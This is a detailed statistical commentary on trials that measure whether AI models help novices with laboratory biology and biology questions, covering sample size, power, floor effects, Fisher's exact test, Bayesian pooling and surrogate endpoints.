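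Twenty-five people dropped out or missed too many sessions, and the main analysis counts them as failures. Without them, four of 64 people succeeded in one arm and five of 64 in the other, and the risk ratio changes only slightly, to 0.80. Four people in the control arm admitted to occasionally using AI tools, and excluding them did not change any conclusion either.

### How the plan arrived at 75 people per arm

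Hong and colleagues used pilot simulations to set a success rate for each core task. They assumed 53% in the control arm and 58% in the AI arm for cell culture, 58.5% and 85.5% for cloning, and 42% and 63% for virus production.

If success in one task had no bearing on success in another, the share completing all three would be the product of the three rates. That gives 0.53 × 0.585 × 0.42 = 13.0% in the control arm and 31.2% in the AI arm. But somebody who is careful enough to keep cells alive is also more likely to succeed in making virus in them, so the team assumed a correlation of 0.40 between those two tasks. For two yes-or-no outcomes with probabilities a and b and correlation ρ, the chance of succeeding in both is:

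P(both) = ab + ρ√[a(1 − a) × b(1 − b)]

In the control arm, this gives 0.223 + 0.4 × 0.246 = 0.321 for cell culture and virus production together. Multiplying by 0.585 for cloning gives 18.8%, the rate in the plan. The same steps for the AI arm give 39.4%, one percentage point below the 40.4% that Hong and colleagues report.

The sample-size formula gives 75 people per arm for detecting a rise in success rate from 18.8% to 40.4% with a one-sided test at the 5% level and 90% power. This figure pools the two rates for the significance threshold; without pooling, the formula gives 73. If the higher rate is 39.4% instead of 40.4%, the pooled version gives 82. Researchers can rarely predict a success rate to within one percentage point, so a figure like 75 is approximate.

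The team aimed for 160 participants to allow for dropout and enrolled 153. When dropouts count as failures, they lower the success rate in both arms, so enrolling a few extra people does not fully make up for them. If the 16% who did not complete the trial would otherwise have succeeded as often as everyone else, the planned success rates fall to about 16% and 34%, and power with 76 people per arm falls from 91% to 84%.

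### Errors that multiply

The trial missed its planned rates by far more than dropout can explain:

| | Control arm, planned | Control arm, observed | AI arm, planned | AI arm, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 55% | 58% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning | 58.5% | 18% | 85.5% | 16% |
| Virus production | 42% | 12% | 63% | 18% |
| All three | 18.8% | 6.6% | 40.4% | 5.2% |

The team predicted the control arm's success rate in cell culture almost correctly, but control participants succeeded less than a third as often as predicted in cloning and virus production. The team also expected AI to help most with cloning, by 27 percentage points, but cloning was the only core task in which the AI arm did slightly worse than the control arm.

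Errors in the task rates compound because the planners multiply the rates together. If three true rates are each a fifth lower than the planners assume, about half as many people complete the sequence as planned (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). If that happened in both arms, a trial with these planned rates would need about 180 people per arm instead of 75.

Pilot studies provide limited protection. Suppose ten people try each of three tasks and six succeed at each. Each estimate of 60% has a standard error of 15.5 points, or 26% of its own value. If the tasks are independent, the product of the three estimates has a relative error about √3 times as large, or 45%. The planners would calculate an end-to-end rate of 22% and could easily be wrong by ten points in either direction. Pilots also tend to share a bias, for instance if the staff who test the tasks are more skilled than the eventual participants,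 and this bias compounds when the estimates are multiplied.

Correlation between the tasks helped the trial by making success on all three more common. If the tasks had been independent, the observed rates in the control arm would have implied that 0.55 × 0.18 × 0.12 = 1.2% of participants, or about one person, completed all three. Five did, because the same participants tended to succeed at several tasks. Nobody could attempt virus production without first succeeding with the cells, and five of the nine control participants who produced virus had also completed the cloning task, compared with 14 of all 76 control participants. The plan's assumed correlation of 0.40 was probably too low, which offset part of its error in the task rates.

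### What forecasters expected

In August 2025, near the end of the trial, Active Site approached the Forecasting Research Institute. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe the resulting survey of 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts). The median respondent expected 12% of the control arm and 27% of the AI arm to complete the core tasks.

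These forecasts would have been a warning if they had come earlier, but they came too late to change the sample size. The table compares them with the trial's plan and with a doubling of the observed base rate, using the simple approximation and a one-sided test at the 5% level.

| Assumed success rates | Control arm | AI arm | Power with 76 per arm | People per arm for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
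| Trial plan | 18.8% | 40.4% | 91% | 53 |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% | 77% | 84 |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% | 45% | 201 |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% | 36% | 279 |
| Observed base rate, doubled | 6.6% | 13.2% | 39% | 251 |

The forecasters' median rates imply a ratio of 2.25 between the arms, close to the plan's 2.15. Power is lower because fewer people succeed. Virologists expected the most success in both arms, but their forecast implied the lowest power in the table because a rise from 30% to 40% is harder to detect than a rise from 12% to 27%.

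Superforecasters came closest to the actual result, but they too overestimated the effect of AI. Parry and colleagues warn that differences between the groups of forecasters are noisy because each group was small. The order of the groups held in more than 75% of their resampled datasets, which is only suggestive evidence for that order.

### Floor effects

Nearly everyone failed in both arms, so 144 of the 153 participants had the same result on the primary endpoint. A participant who gave up in the second week and one who was a single clone short in the last week both count as failures. This loss of information is called a floor effect. AI could have improved many participants' performance considerably without any of them succeeding as a result.

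The sample-size formula shows what a low base rate costs. For a doubling from a base rate p, with a one-sided test at 5% and 80% power, it simplifies to:

n per arm = 6.18 × (3 − 5p) / p

| Base rate | Rate in the AI arm | People per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 62 |
| 10% | 20% | 155 |
| 6.6% | 13.2% | 251 |
| 2% | 4% | 897 |
| 1% | 2% | 1,824 |

When success is rare, the 5p term in the formula has little effect, so halving the base rate roughly doubles the required sample and the expected number of successes stays almost constant. At a base rate of 6.6%, 251 people per arm would produce about 17 successes in the control arm and 33 in the AI arm. At 1%, 1,824 people per arm would produce about 18 and 36. A trial therefore needs roughly 50 successes in total to detect a doubling, and Active Site's trial had nine.

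The width of the interval also depends mainly on the number of successes. The standard error of the natural logarithm of the risk ratio is approximately √(1/4 − 1/77 + 1/5 − 1/76) = 0.65, where 4 and 5 are the numbers of successes in the two groups and 77 and 76 are the numbers of people. The terms 1/4 and 1/5 account for nearly all of it. Going 1.96 standard errors either side of the log risk ratio and converting back to a ratio gives an interval from 0.22 to 2.8, close to the one Hong and colleagues calculated with a more accurate method.

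An endpoint that combines several tasks can require fewer participants than a single task if the control arm succeeds often enough. Suppose half the control arm succeeds in each of three independent tasks and AI raises each rate by a quarter, to 62.5%. Detecting that gain in a single task takes about 190 people per arm. Because the gains multiply across tasks, the share completing all three rises from 12.5% to 24.4%, and detecting that takes only about 130. But if the control arm succeeds in each task 20% of the time and AI again raises each rate by a quarter, to 25%, a single task needs about 860 people per arm and all three together need about 2,480. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates that suited a combined endpoint, but the rates they observed in two of the three tasks did not suit one.

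A floor effect can also appear when participants only write plans. In Reflection AI's comparison of two models, with ten people per group, the group using the Beam model submitted fewer plans that scored above zero than the other group did. When some plans score zero, the difference between the groups' average scores depends partly on how many people in each group scored above zero.

### From a z-test to Fisher's exact test

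Hong and colleagues originally registered a z-test, which divides the difference between the two rates by its standard error and compares the result with the bell curve. This works well when each arm has many successes and failures. With nine successes, the result can take only a few values, and the bell curve can misestimate how often the extreme ones occur. The team therefore changed to Fisher's exact test in its statistical analysis plan, which it completed before learning who was in which arm.

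Fisher's test does not rely on a bell-curve approximation. It starts from the assumption that AI made no difference, so the same nine people would have succeeded in either arm and random assignment alone determined how many of them were in the AI arm. The test then calculates the share of all possible ways to assign 77 of the 153 people to the AI arm that would put at least as many of the nine there as in the actual trial.

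| Successes in the AI arm | Successes in the control arm | Risk ratio | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 4 | 1.2 | 0.51 |
| 6 | 3 | 2.0 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 2 | 3.5 | 0.09 |
| 8 | 1 | 7.9 | 0.02 |

Active Site acknowledges that one or two lucky participants can change the result, and the table shows by how much. If random assignment had swapped two of the five successful control participants with two unsuccessful participants in the AI arm, the trial would have reported a doubling of the success rate instead of a slight decline. Even seven successes in the AI arm and two in the control arm, a risk ratio of 3.5, would not have been statistically significant.

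The choice of test would have mattered if the split had been seven successes against two. The z-test gives a p-value of 0.045 for that split, which is significant at the 5% level, while Fisher's test gives 0.086. Both tests give p-values far above 5% for the trial's actual result, so the change of test did not affect the conclusion.

Fisher's test is reliable but has less power than the z-test. With nine successes in total, only a split of eight to one or nine to none would have been significant, so the actual chance of a false positive was 1.8% instead of the nominal 5%. At the forecasters' rates of 12% and 27%, power is 77% with the z-test but only about 70% with Fisher's. The plan for 75 people per arm assumed a z-test, so the later switch to Fisher's test made the trial's power somewhat lower than planned, even before accounting for the low success rates. With the control arm's five successes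 unchanged, the AI arm would have needed at least 13 for a significant result.

The team also lowered the success threshold for the virus production task to a fifth of the original amount of virus. They had been able to supply only small volumes of some materials, and they set the new threshold to match what their own staff could achieve. They made this change after the laboratory work had ended, which would normally be a warning sign.

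But the team changed the threshold before it knew which samples came from which arm. If AI had no effect, a threshold chosen blind is equally likely to favor either arm, so the change does not increase the risk of a false positive. It can only have added successes, which helps a trial with so few. However, it makes the shortfall against the plan look smaller than it was. The planned rate of 18.8% was set before the change, and under the original threshold the control arm's rate could have been below 6.6%.

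### What post-hoc power can and cannot establish

After the trial, Hong and colleagues recalculated its power using the 6.6% success rate they had observed in the control arm. They report about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2, which corresponds to a 12.3% success rate in the AI arm, and 73% power to detect an odds ratio of 3, which corresponds to 17.4%.

Both figures seem too high for the test the trial used. For Fisher's test with groups of 77 and 76 people and a base rate of 6.6%, an exact calculation gives power of about 24% for an odds ratio of 2 and 58% for an odds ratio of 3. The simple z-test approximation gives 34% and 67%, which are closer to the published values, so the team may have calculated power for a less conservative method.

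Gan objects that post-hoc power only restates the p-value. The objection applies to power calculated from the observed effect, which here would be about 2% because the AI arm did slightly worse. Hong and colleagues took only the base rate from the data and chose the odds ratios themselves, so their calculation does not just restate the p-value. It shows the design's power at the success rates novices actually achieve.

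The power calculation is useful for planning another trial and helps explain a non-significant result. If AI had raised the success rate from 6.6% to 12.3%, this trial would probably have missed it. To judge how likely such a rise is given the trial's results, readers need the interval, or an analysis that combines the data with prior expectations, rather than the power calculation.

Post-hoc power is also uncertain because the base rate is uncertain. Five successes in 76 people (6.6%) are compatible with a true rate between about 2.8% and 14.5%. Across that range, the power to detect an odds ratio of 2 rises from about 20% to about 50%. If the true rate is below 6.6%, a new trial sized on exactly that figure could also be underpowered, though less severely than the original.

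### Was the trial informative?

Hong and colleagues state that their trial was "underpowered to detect significant effects" because so few people succeeded. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, nevertheless calls the result "very informative" in a post for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. His reasons are that it surprised most experts and superforecasters, leading several people to lower their estimates of the risk, and that it established how well novices do without AI, which had been a major point of disagreement.

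The two claims are compatible because power depends on the size of the effect. The observed counts (five of 76 and four of 77) are about 850,000 times as probable if the true rate is 6% in both arms as they are if the forecasters' medians of 12% and 27% are right. The same 6% rate makes them about 80 times as probable as the superforecasters' 8% and 16% do, but only 2.6 times as probable as a doubling from 4% to 8% does. The trial was therefore informative about the large effects that many people expected, but it is only weak evidence against a doubling from a low base.

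The intervals lead to the same conclusion. The median forecaster predicted a gain of 15 points, which is far above the upper limit of 6.9 points for the risk difference. A twofold risk ratio is well within the ratio's interval, which ends at 2.62.

Forecasters also overestimated success in the control arm, by nearly a factor of two at the median, and the virologists did so by more than a factor of four, so some of the surprise had little to do with AI. When tasks are this hard, both arms will have similar success rates whether AI is useless or only moderately helpful. Someone who expected a 15-point gain because they thought the tasks were easy should mainly revise their estimate of how hard the tasks are. Righetti's second reason is more convincing here, because knowing the base rate is valuable whatever AI contributes, although an interval from 2.8% to 14.5% leaves that rate quite uncertain.

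The forecasters revised their estimates only slightly. Three months after the first survey, Parry and colleagues told them the result and asked again about the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. Of the 65 people who answered, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. How surprising a result is also depends on who is asked, so surprise is a weaker measure of a trial's value than the range of effects its data exclude. Hong and colleagues also analysed partial progress and pooled all tasks in a Bayesian model. These analyses suggest a modest benefit from AI that the primary endpoint could not detect.

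### Newer models

The participants used models from mid-2025 and got access to two newer ones, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, only in the trial's last weeks. No completed wet-laboratory trial with 2026 models seems to have been published by November 2026. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review from September, still cites the Active Site trial for its evidence on novices' laboratory work. Reflection AI reports that it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

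There is some reason to expect a different result. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks to see where the AI arm went wrong in the cloning task. Before any laboratory work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA, a step they could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as having chosen correctly. But many of them had requested a mix of right and wrong pieces and then used the wrong ones. The reanalysis found that only 29 people used both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 succeeded.

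The success rate in the hands-on part of the task may have been as high as 41% (12 of the 29 people who chose the right pieces and method). Bad advice from the models may therefore explain part of the failure that others attributed to a lack of practical skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. If all 60 people had started with the right pieces and method and succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have completed the cloning task instead of 12. This estimate is optimistic because the 29 were probably more capable than the rest.

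A repeat of the trial could miss even a doubling of success in the AI arm. If twice as many people in that arm completed the cloning task and end-to-end success also doubled, the end-to-end rate would rise from 5.2% to 10.4%. With a control rate of 6.6%, a trial with 76 people per arm would detect the difference at most one time in five. Reaching 80% power would take about 660 people per arm.

The forecasters expect less than that. After learning the result, they gave a median prediction that 7% of the AI arm would succeed in a repeat in 2026 and 11% in 2030. If the control rate stayed at 6.6%, detecting an AI-arm rate of 11% with 80% power would take about 510 people per arm. A trial of the original size would be adequate only for much larger effects. It would have about 80% power for the 15-point uplift that Righetti gives as an example of a future finding, and about 95% if 25% of the AI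 arm and 5% of the control arm succeeded. Asked to assume the 25% and 5% success rates, the forecasters gave a median estimate of 0.7% for the risk of a major outbreak.

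## More measurements from the same people: partial progress, pooling and question sets

Recruiting hundreds more people for eight weeks of laboratory work would be expensive, so researchers also try to learn more from each participant. They can score each task separately, record how quickly and how far each person got, combine all the tasks in one statistical model, or replace the laboratory work with questions that take an hour or two. These methods reduce uncertainty, but they measure something other than end-to-end success, and readers have to judge how well the results predict that success.

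### One task at a time

Active Site's participants attempted two tasks besides the three in the core sequence. They began by measuring small volumes accurately with a pipette, and late in the trial they could try to measure the amount of RNA in a sample. Hong and colleagues report these results for the five tasks.

| Task | Control arm | AI arm | Risk ratio (95% interval) | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
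| Pipetting | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) | 0.33 |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) | 0.059 |
| Molecular cloning | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) | 0.75 |
| Virus production | 11.8% | 18.2% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) | 0.19 |
| RNA measurement | 6.6% | 10.4% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) | 0.29 |

Cell culture has a much narrower interval than the other core tasks because 95 of the 153 participants succeeded at it. Its p-value is just above 0.05 with Fisher's exact test, which replaced the original z-test. The z-test would have given 0.042, and it would have been reliable here because both arms had plenty of successes and failures.

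However, cell culture was one of four secondary endpoints, and the team made no adjustment for multiple tests, arguing that each task measures a distinct skill. If AI had no effect and the four tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 5% would still be about 19%. A Bonferroni correction would require a p-value below 1.25%, and neither test meets that threshold.

The result looks stronger among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. In that group, 51 of 64 people in the AI arm and 40 of 64 in the control arm succeeded at cell culture (p = 0.025). But attendance comes after random assignment, so AI may have influenced who stayed, and the two groups may no longer be comparable. The exclusions were similar in both arms, with 13 people removed from the AI arm and 12 from the control arm, including two from each who had succeeded.

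### How fast and how far

A yes-or-no endpoint counts a success on day 20 the same as a success on day 50. To use the timing, Hong and colleagues calculated the average number of days participants went without success in a 53-day window, counting 53 days for anyone who stayed to the end and never succeeded. For cell culture, the average was 39.3 days in the control arm and 33.3 in the AI arm. The difference of 6.0 days (95% interval 1.0 to 11.0) is about 2.3 standard errors from zero, compared with 1.7 for the difference in success rates.

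The six-day difference partly reflects the larger number of people who succeeded at all, although *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on the trial, describes it as participants with AI succeeding six days faster. Someone who would have failed without AI but succeeds on day 40 with it adds 13 days to the total. Participants also chose how to divide their time between tasks, so some of the difference could come from the AI arm working on the cells first. In the harder tasks, timing adds little information because most people never finished. The average time for cloning was about 42 days out of a possible 44 in both arms.

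Partial progress is more informative when few people finish. Hong and colleagues divided each task after pipetting into five to seven steps, from starting the task to completing it, and recorded the furthest step each person reached. They analysed these records with a proportional-odds model, which assumes that AI multiplies the odds of reaching at least a given step by the same amount at every step:

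odds of reaching step k or beyond in the AI arm = odds ratio × odds of reaching step k or beyond in the control arm

Suppose 80% of the control arm reaches the first step of a task, 50% the second and 10% the last. If AI access doubles the odds of reaching each step (an odds ratio of 2), the AI arm's rates are 89%, 67% and 18%. A trial that counts only people who reach the last step needs about 220 participants per arm to detect this effect with 80% power in a one-sided test at the 5% level. A trial that uses the furthest step each person reaches needs about 87 per arm.

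In the actual trial, the posterior probability that AI improved progress ranged from 81% to 96% across the four tasks. A posterior probability combines the data with a prior, the distribution the researchers assume before seeing the data. Here it is the probability of any benefit, however small. With a weak prior, 81% corresponds to a one-sided p-value of about 0.19 and 96% to about 0.04, so the evidence for most of the tasks is suggestive at best.

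The AI arm was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps, but the steps are far from independent. Anyone who reaches the fifth step has also passed the first four, and the same people attempt all the tasks, so a few extra persistent people in one arm can put it ahead at almost every step. The result is therefore weaker evidence than getting 21 heads in 22 independent coin tosses, where a fair coin would give at least 21 heads only about five times in a million.

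The steps also differ in how well they measure skill. Participants reported their own task starts, and they knew whether they had AI. A chatbot that encourages people to begin would increase the number of reported starts without making those people more capable.

The assumption of a constant odds ratio is also questionable in cloning, where the AI arm fell behind only at the last step. The odds ratio was 1.29 for making at least one acceptable piece of DNA and 0.82 for making both pieces without errors. This difference could be due to chance, but if it is real, using a single odds ratio for all steps would hide it.

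### Partial pooling, step by step

Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks, which gave them 765 yes-or-no outcomes from 153 people. Their preferred model can be written as:

log-odds of success = task difficulty + participant skill + effect of AI on that task (AI arm only)

The skill term allows for some people being better at every task. Partial pooling connects the effects of AI on different tasks. The model assumes the true effects vary around a common average with standard deviation τ, and estimates the average and τ together with the individual effects. If τ is zero, AI has the same effect on every task and the estimates all equal the average. If τ is very large, the tasks provide no information about each other.

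Between these extremes, each estimate is a weighted average of the task's own result and the common average. The weight on the task's own result is:

weight = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here s is the standard error of the task's own result. For cloning, the observed odds ratio is 0.82, which has a logarithm of −0.20 with a standard error of 0.43. If τ is 0.3, the weight on cloning's own result is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.19), or about one third. The average odds ratio across the five tasks is about 1.39 (logarithm 0.33). One third of −0.20 plus two thirds of 0.33 is about 0.16, or an odds ratio of 1.17. The small disadvantage becomes a small advantage because partial pooling treats most of the poor result in cloning as chance.

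The table repeats this calculation for other values of τ. The calculation is simplified and leaves out participant skill, so the figures differ from the published model's.

| Assumed τ | Odds ratio for cloning | Odds ratio for cell culture | 95% interval for a new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (complete pooling) | 1.40 | 1.40 | 0.97 to 2.0 |
| 0.3 | 1.17 | 1.55 | 0.66 to 2.9 |
| 1 | 0.89 | 1.74 | 0.16 to 12 |
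| No pooling | 0.82 | 1.79 | cannot be estimated |

Changing τ hardly affects the average but greatly changes the range of plausible effects on a new task. Five tasks provide little information about τ. The observed odds ratios vary no more than we would expect by chance if AI had the same effect on every task, but they are also consistent with moderate differences in the true effects. The prior for τ therefore considerably affects the upper limit. Hong and colleagues describe their priors only as "weakly informative", so readers can't easily judge the size of that effect from the paper.

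### What the two pooled estimates describe

The pooled model produced two main risk ratios, which are easy to confuse. The ratio for completing the core sequence is 1.32, with a 95% credible interval of 0.69 to 2.35 and a 78% probability that the ratio is above 1. The ratio for a hypothetical new task is 1.42, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and a probability of 85.5%.

For the core sequence, the team used the fitted model to simulate each participant's outcomes on the three tasks, then compared the arms. The figure of 1.32 is an average over the people who took part and applies to those three tasks. For the new task, the team simulated people and tasks that were not in the trial, drawing skill levels, task difficulties and AI effects from the distributions that the model had fitted to the five actual tasks. The figure of 1.42 is an average over those draws.

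Clinical statisticians make a similar prediction when they use past trials to estimate the results of a future control group. Weber (2026) explains in *Getting started with RBesT (binary)* that such a prediction has to allow for uncertainty in the average and for differences between trials. In the Active Site analysis, tasks take the place of trials. The prediction is only meaningful for tasks that resemble those five. A risk ratio also depends on the task's difficulty. An odds ratio of 1.6 corresponds to a risk ratio of 1.5 if 10% of the control arm succeeds, but only 1.2 if 55% does.

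The observed risk ratio for the core sequence was 0.79, with a confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Pooling moved the estimate above 1 and roughly halved the width of the interval on a logarithmic scale, which would otherwise have required almost four times as many participants. The additional precision comes from assuming that the five effects are related, so the narrower interval is not justified if the effect on pipetting is uninformative about the effect on virus production.

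The team chose this analysis after the trial, knowing that few people had completed the sequence. It fitted four models and compared them by leave-one-out cross-validation, which repeatedly hides one data point and measures how well the model predicts it from the others. The comparison strongly favored including participant skill. The preferred model scored −309 (higher is better), while the same model without the skill term scored −363. But a model with separate AI effects for each task scored −311, barely worse than the preferred model, which partially pooled them. Cross-validation therefore supports the claim that participants differed in skill, but the pooling of AI's effects remains mostly an assumption.

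Post-hoc analysis lets researchers search for the model with the most striking result. There is little sign of that here, because all four models gave similar pooled estimates and the published intervals are consistent with no effect. Still, the probabilities of 78% and 85.5% depend on the model and the priors being right, and neither would convince a reader who began with serious doubts.

### Why a ratio for one task does not limit the whole sequence

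Hong and colleagues conclude that average uplift for a single task is probably modest and that effects above about 2.6-fold are unlikely. Uplift for a whole project could be larger. If AI multiplied the success rate by the same ratio in each of three tasks, and success in each task were independent of the others, the ratio for completing all three would be the cube of the single-task ratio. The estimate of 1.42 would become 2.9, and the upper limit of 2.62 would become 18.

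A ratio of 18 is too extreme for this trial. Since 55% of the control arm succeeded at cell culture, AI could not have multiplied that rate by more than 1.8. The interval for a new task also partly reflects differences between tasks, and AI is unlikely to be unusually helpful in all three tasks. If the three ratios varied independently, the upper limit for their product would be about 8.

Differences in skill also reduce compounding. Suppose one person in ten is skilled and succeeds at each task 70% of the time, while everyone else succeeds 10% of the time. AI multiplies everyone's odds of success on each task by 1.5. The overall success rate for a single task rises from 16% to 20.6%, a ratio of 1.29, which would compound to 2.1 over three tasks if everyone were equally skilled. But the share completing all three tasks rises only from 3.5% to 5.0%, a ratio of 1.4, because nearly all the people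 who complete them are skilled and were already likely to succeed at each task.

The effects on individual tasks did not compound in the trial's own results either. The observed risk ratios for the three core tasks multiply to 1.6, but the observed end-to-end ratio was 0.79. With only nine end-to-end successes, the difference could easily be chance, but one would also expect it if the people AI helped with cell culture then failed at cloning.

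The end-to-end estimates are therefore the ones to use for the sequence in this trial. Their upper limits are 2.35 with pooling and 2.62 without. The unpooled limit matches the limit for a hypothetical new task only by coincidence. A real project would involve more stages, since the trial left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory. If a ratio of 1.42 applied independently to six stages, the combined ratio would be about 8.

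The 1.42 is a ratio of success rates for whole tasks, but *From Protocol to Pipette* describes this 1.4-fold improvement as one in "step-by-step advancement". That phrase fits the analysis of the furthest step reached.

### Questions instead of laboratory work

Researchers can get far more scores per person by asking questions. In the second large uplift study of February 2026, Zhang and colleagues, mainly from the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, tested novices on eight sets of biology tasks. Ten people without a scientific background answered questions from six sets over two months. Another 47 with scientific backgrounds and programming experience worked on long computer-based tasks from the other two sets, usually one task each.

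| Question or task set | Number of questions or tasks | Maximum time for each |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 60 | 1.5 hours |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 40 | 1.5 hours |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 40 | 1.5 hours |
| LAB-Bench | 28 | 1.5 hours |
| World Class Biology | 20 | 6 hours |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 18 | 4 hours |
| Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark | 3 | 5 hours |
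| Long-Form Virology | 1 | 13 hours |

Participants with AI could use several models from mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. The others could search the internet without AI features. Everyone recorded a best guess and a confidence rating every 30 minutes.

Novices with AI gave about 3.5 times as many correct answers as those without it, based on the paper's reported accuracies of just over 17% and about 5%. The paper says they were 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87, but 4.16 is almost certainly an odds ratio. The paper labels the interval as one for an odds ratio, and a rise from 5% to 18% gives an odds ratio of 4.17.

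On the virology test, the average score was 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without. On the human pathogen test, it was 41.3% with AI and 10.4% without. The clear exception was the long virology task, on which people with AI scored 53.4% and people without it scored 58.2%. Zhang and colleagues had given both groups the scientific paper that contained most of what they needed, so AI could help less. Both groups scored zero on one of the three tasks in the Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark, which shows that computer tasks can have floor effects too.

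Novices with AI scored above human experts on three of the four question sets with expert scores. Some of this advantage may come from extra time, since novices had up to 90 minutes per question and experts had only 15 to 30.

Novices with AI did not always outperform AI alone. On the molecular biology test, they scored 25.3%, compared with 49.2% for AI alone. On Humanity's Last Exam, they scored 27.8%, compared with 21.1% for the best model alone. People can apparently add something on some kinds of question, or at least combine several models usefully.

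### Why this study found an effect

A question produces a score within hours, while each participant in the Active Site trial took eight weeks to produce one end-to-end result. But answers from the same person are not independent. With 20 questions per person and a correlation of 0.3 between a person's answers, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, so the 20 answers give about as much information as single answers from three different people. Forty questions would raise that equivalent number of people only to 3.1, and the limit for any number of questions is 1/0.3, or about 3.3. The half-hourly guesses add even less, because successive guesses about the same question are nearly the same measurement.

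The size of the effect mattered at least as much. Detecting a rise in accuracy from 5% to 17% with 80% power, using a one-sided test at the 5% significance level, takes about 81 independent answers per arm. That is about 27 people per arm if each person provides the equivalent of three independent answers. If AI had raised accuracy by a factor of only 1.42, from 5% to 7.1%, the same trial would have needed about 530 people per arm.

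Zhang and colleagues could use only ten people on the question sets because each person answered some questions with AI and others without it, so differences in general ability largely cancel out. If ten people answer 40 questions each, with the same correlation of 0.3 as before, and everyone answers half the questions with AI and half without, the standard error of the difference is about 2.6 points. If five people always have AI and five never do, it is about 11 points, and a true difference of 12 points would usually go undetected.

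This design has its own weaknesses. Participants alternated between conditions in a fixed rather than a random order, and what they learned from the AI may have helped them later without it. They were not blinded, earned an hourly wage with no reward for correct answers, and could stop when they felt they were making no progress. Someone who had just worked with AI might give up sooner without it, which would exaggerate the measured effect of AI.

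If AI helps some people much more than others, ten participants give only a rough idea of the average benefit among novices in general, however many questions each one answers. The paper does not describe the statistical model behind the 4.16 estimate, so it is unclear how much the interval accounts for this variation. But the effect is so large that a somewhat wider interval would probably still exclude no effect.

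### Do answers and early steps predict finished work?

A substitute endpoint is an outcome measured in place of the one researchers care about. People who do well on a good substitute should also do well on the real outcome, and any improvement that AI causes in the substitute must lead to a corresponding improvement in the real outcome. A test score may predict laboratory success among people who work alone, because both depend on what they know. But a novice who copies the right answer from a chatbot gets a higher score without gaining the knowledge that made the score a useful predictor.

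Together, the two studies suggest that this is a real problem. They used many of the same AI models, yet novices gave about 3.5 times as many correct answers with AI, while the upper limit on the corresponding ratio for end-to-end success in the laboratory was 2.62. The comparison is indirect because the participants and tasks differed, but a planner who had used the question results to predict the laboratory results would have greatly overestimated the benefit of AI.

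The Active Site trial also allows a comparison between early progress and success. Before the trial, Hong and colleagues registered an intermediate milestone for each task.

| Task | Reached the milestone, AI arm | Reached the milestone, control arm | Succeeded, AI arm | Succeeded, control arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 58 | 49 | 53 | 42 |
| Molecular cloning | 22 | 18 | 12 | 14 |
| Virus production | 10 | 10 | 14 | 9 |
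| RNA measurement | 14 | 7 | 8 | 5 |

In cell culture, the AI arm's lead at the milestone persisted to the end. In cloning, more people in the AI arm than in the other arm reached the milestone, but fewer succeeded. In RNA measurement, the AI arm's lead shrank from seven people to three. In virus production, the arms were level at the milestone, but the AI arm led by five people at the end. These numbers are too small to establish that milestones are poor predictors of success, but they offer little support for measuring milestones instead.

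In virus production, more people in the AI arm succeeded than reached the milestone, so at least four must have succeeded without reaching it. The milestone required at least 25% of cells to show a fluorescent marker, while success depended on the amount of virus, for which the team had lowered its threshold. Since people could succeed without reaching the milestone, it was not really a step towards success. The analysis of the furthest step reached lowered the marker threshold to 5% of cells, and at that threshold the AI arm was ahead. The apparent benefit of AI can thus depend on how researchers define the steps.

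Participants with more prior biology experience were no more likely to succeed at cell culture, but everyone in the trial was close to a beginner, which makes a relationship hard to detect. Higher scores on a test of non-verbal reasoning did predict success, with an odds ratio of 1.9 per standard deviation. Participants in both arms named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model, which suggests that they needed to see how to do things as well as read about them.

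Partial outcomes are still worth measuring because they are less prone to floor effects. Hong and colleagues argue that people who reach later steps may be more likely to succeed eventually, and real attackers would not have to stop after eight weeks. Partial outcomes can also show where AI helps. In cloning, the AI arm submitted its first requests for materials sooner but requested the right materials at about the same rate, which fits the other evidence that the models gave bad advice.

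How much a digital task reveals also depends on the threat. Scale AI notes in its own summary of the study that people would still have to turn knowledge from a digital setting into real-world action. But *From Protocol to Pipette* describes a scenario in which a novice uses AI to design an experiment, and trained staff or an automated laboratory carries it out. The novice's lack of manual skill would then matter much less, and a score for the design would measure the novice's actual contribution. The commentary calls this route relatively unexplored and proposes testing it with controls and physical outcomes.

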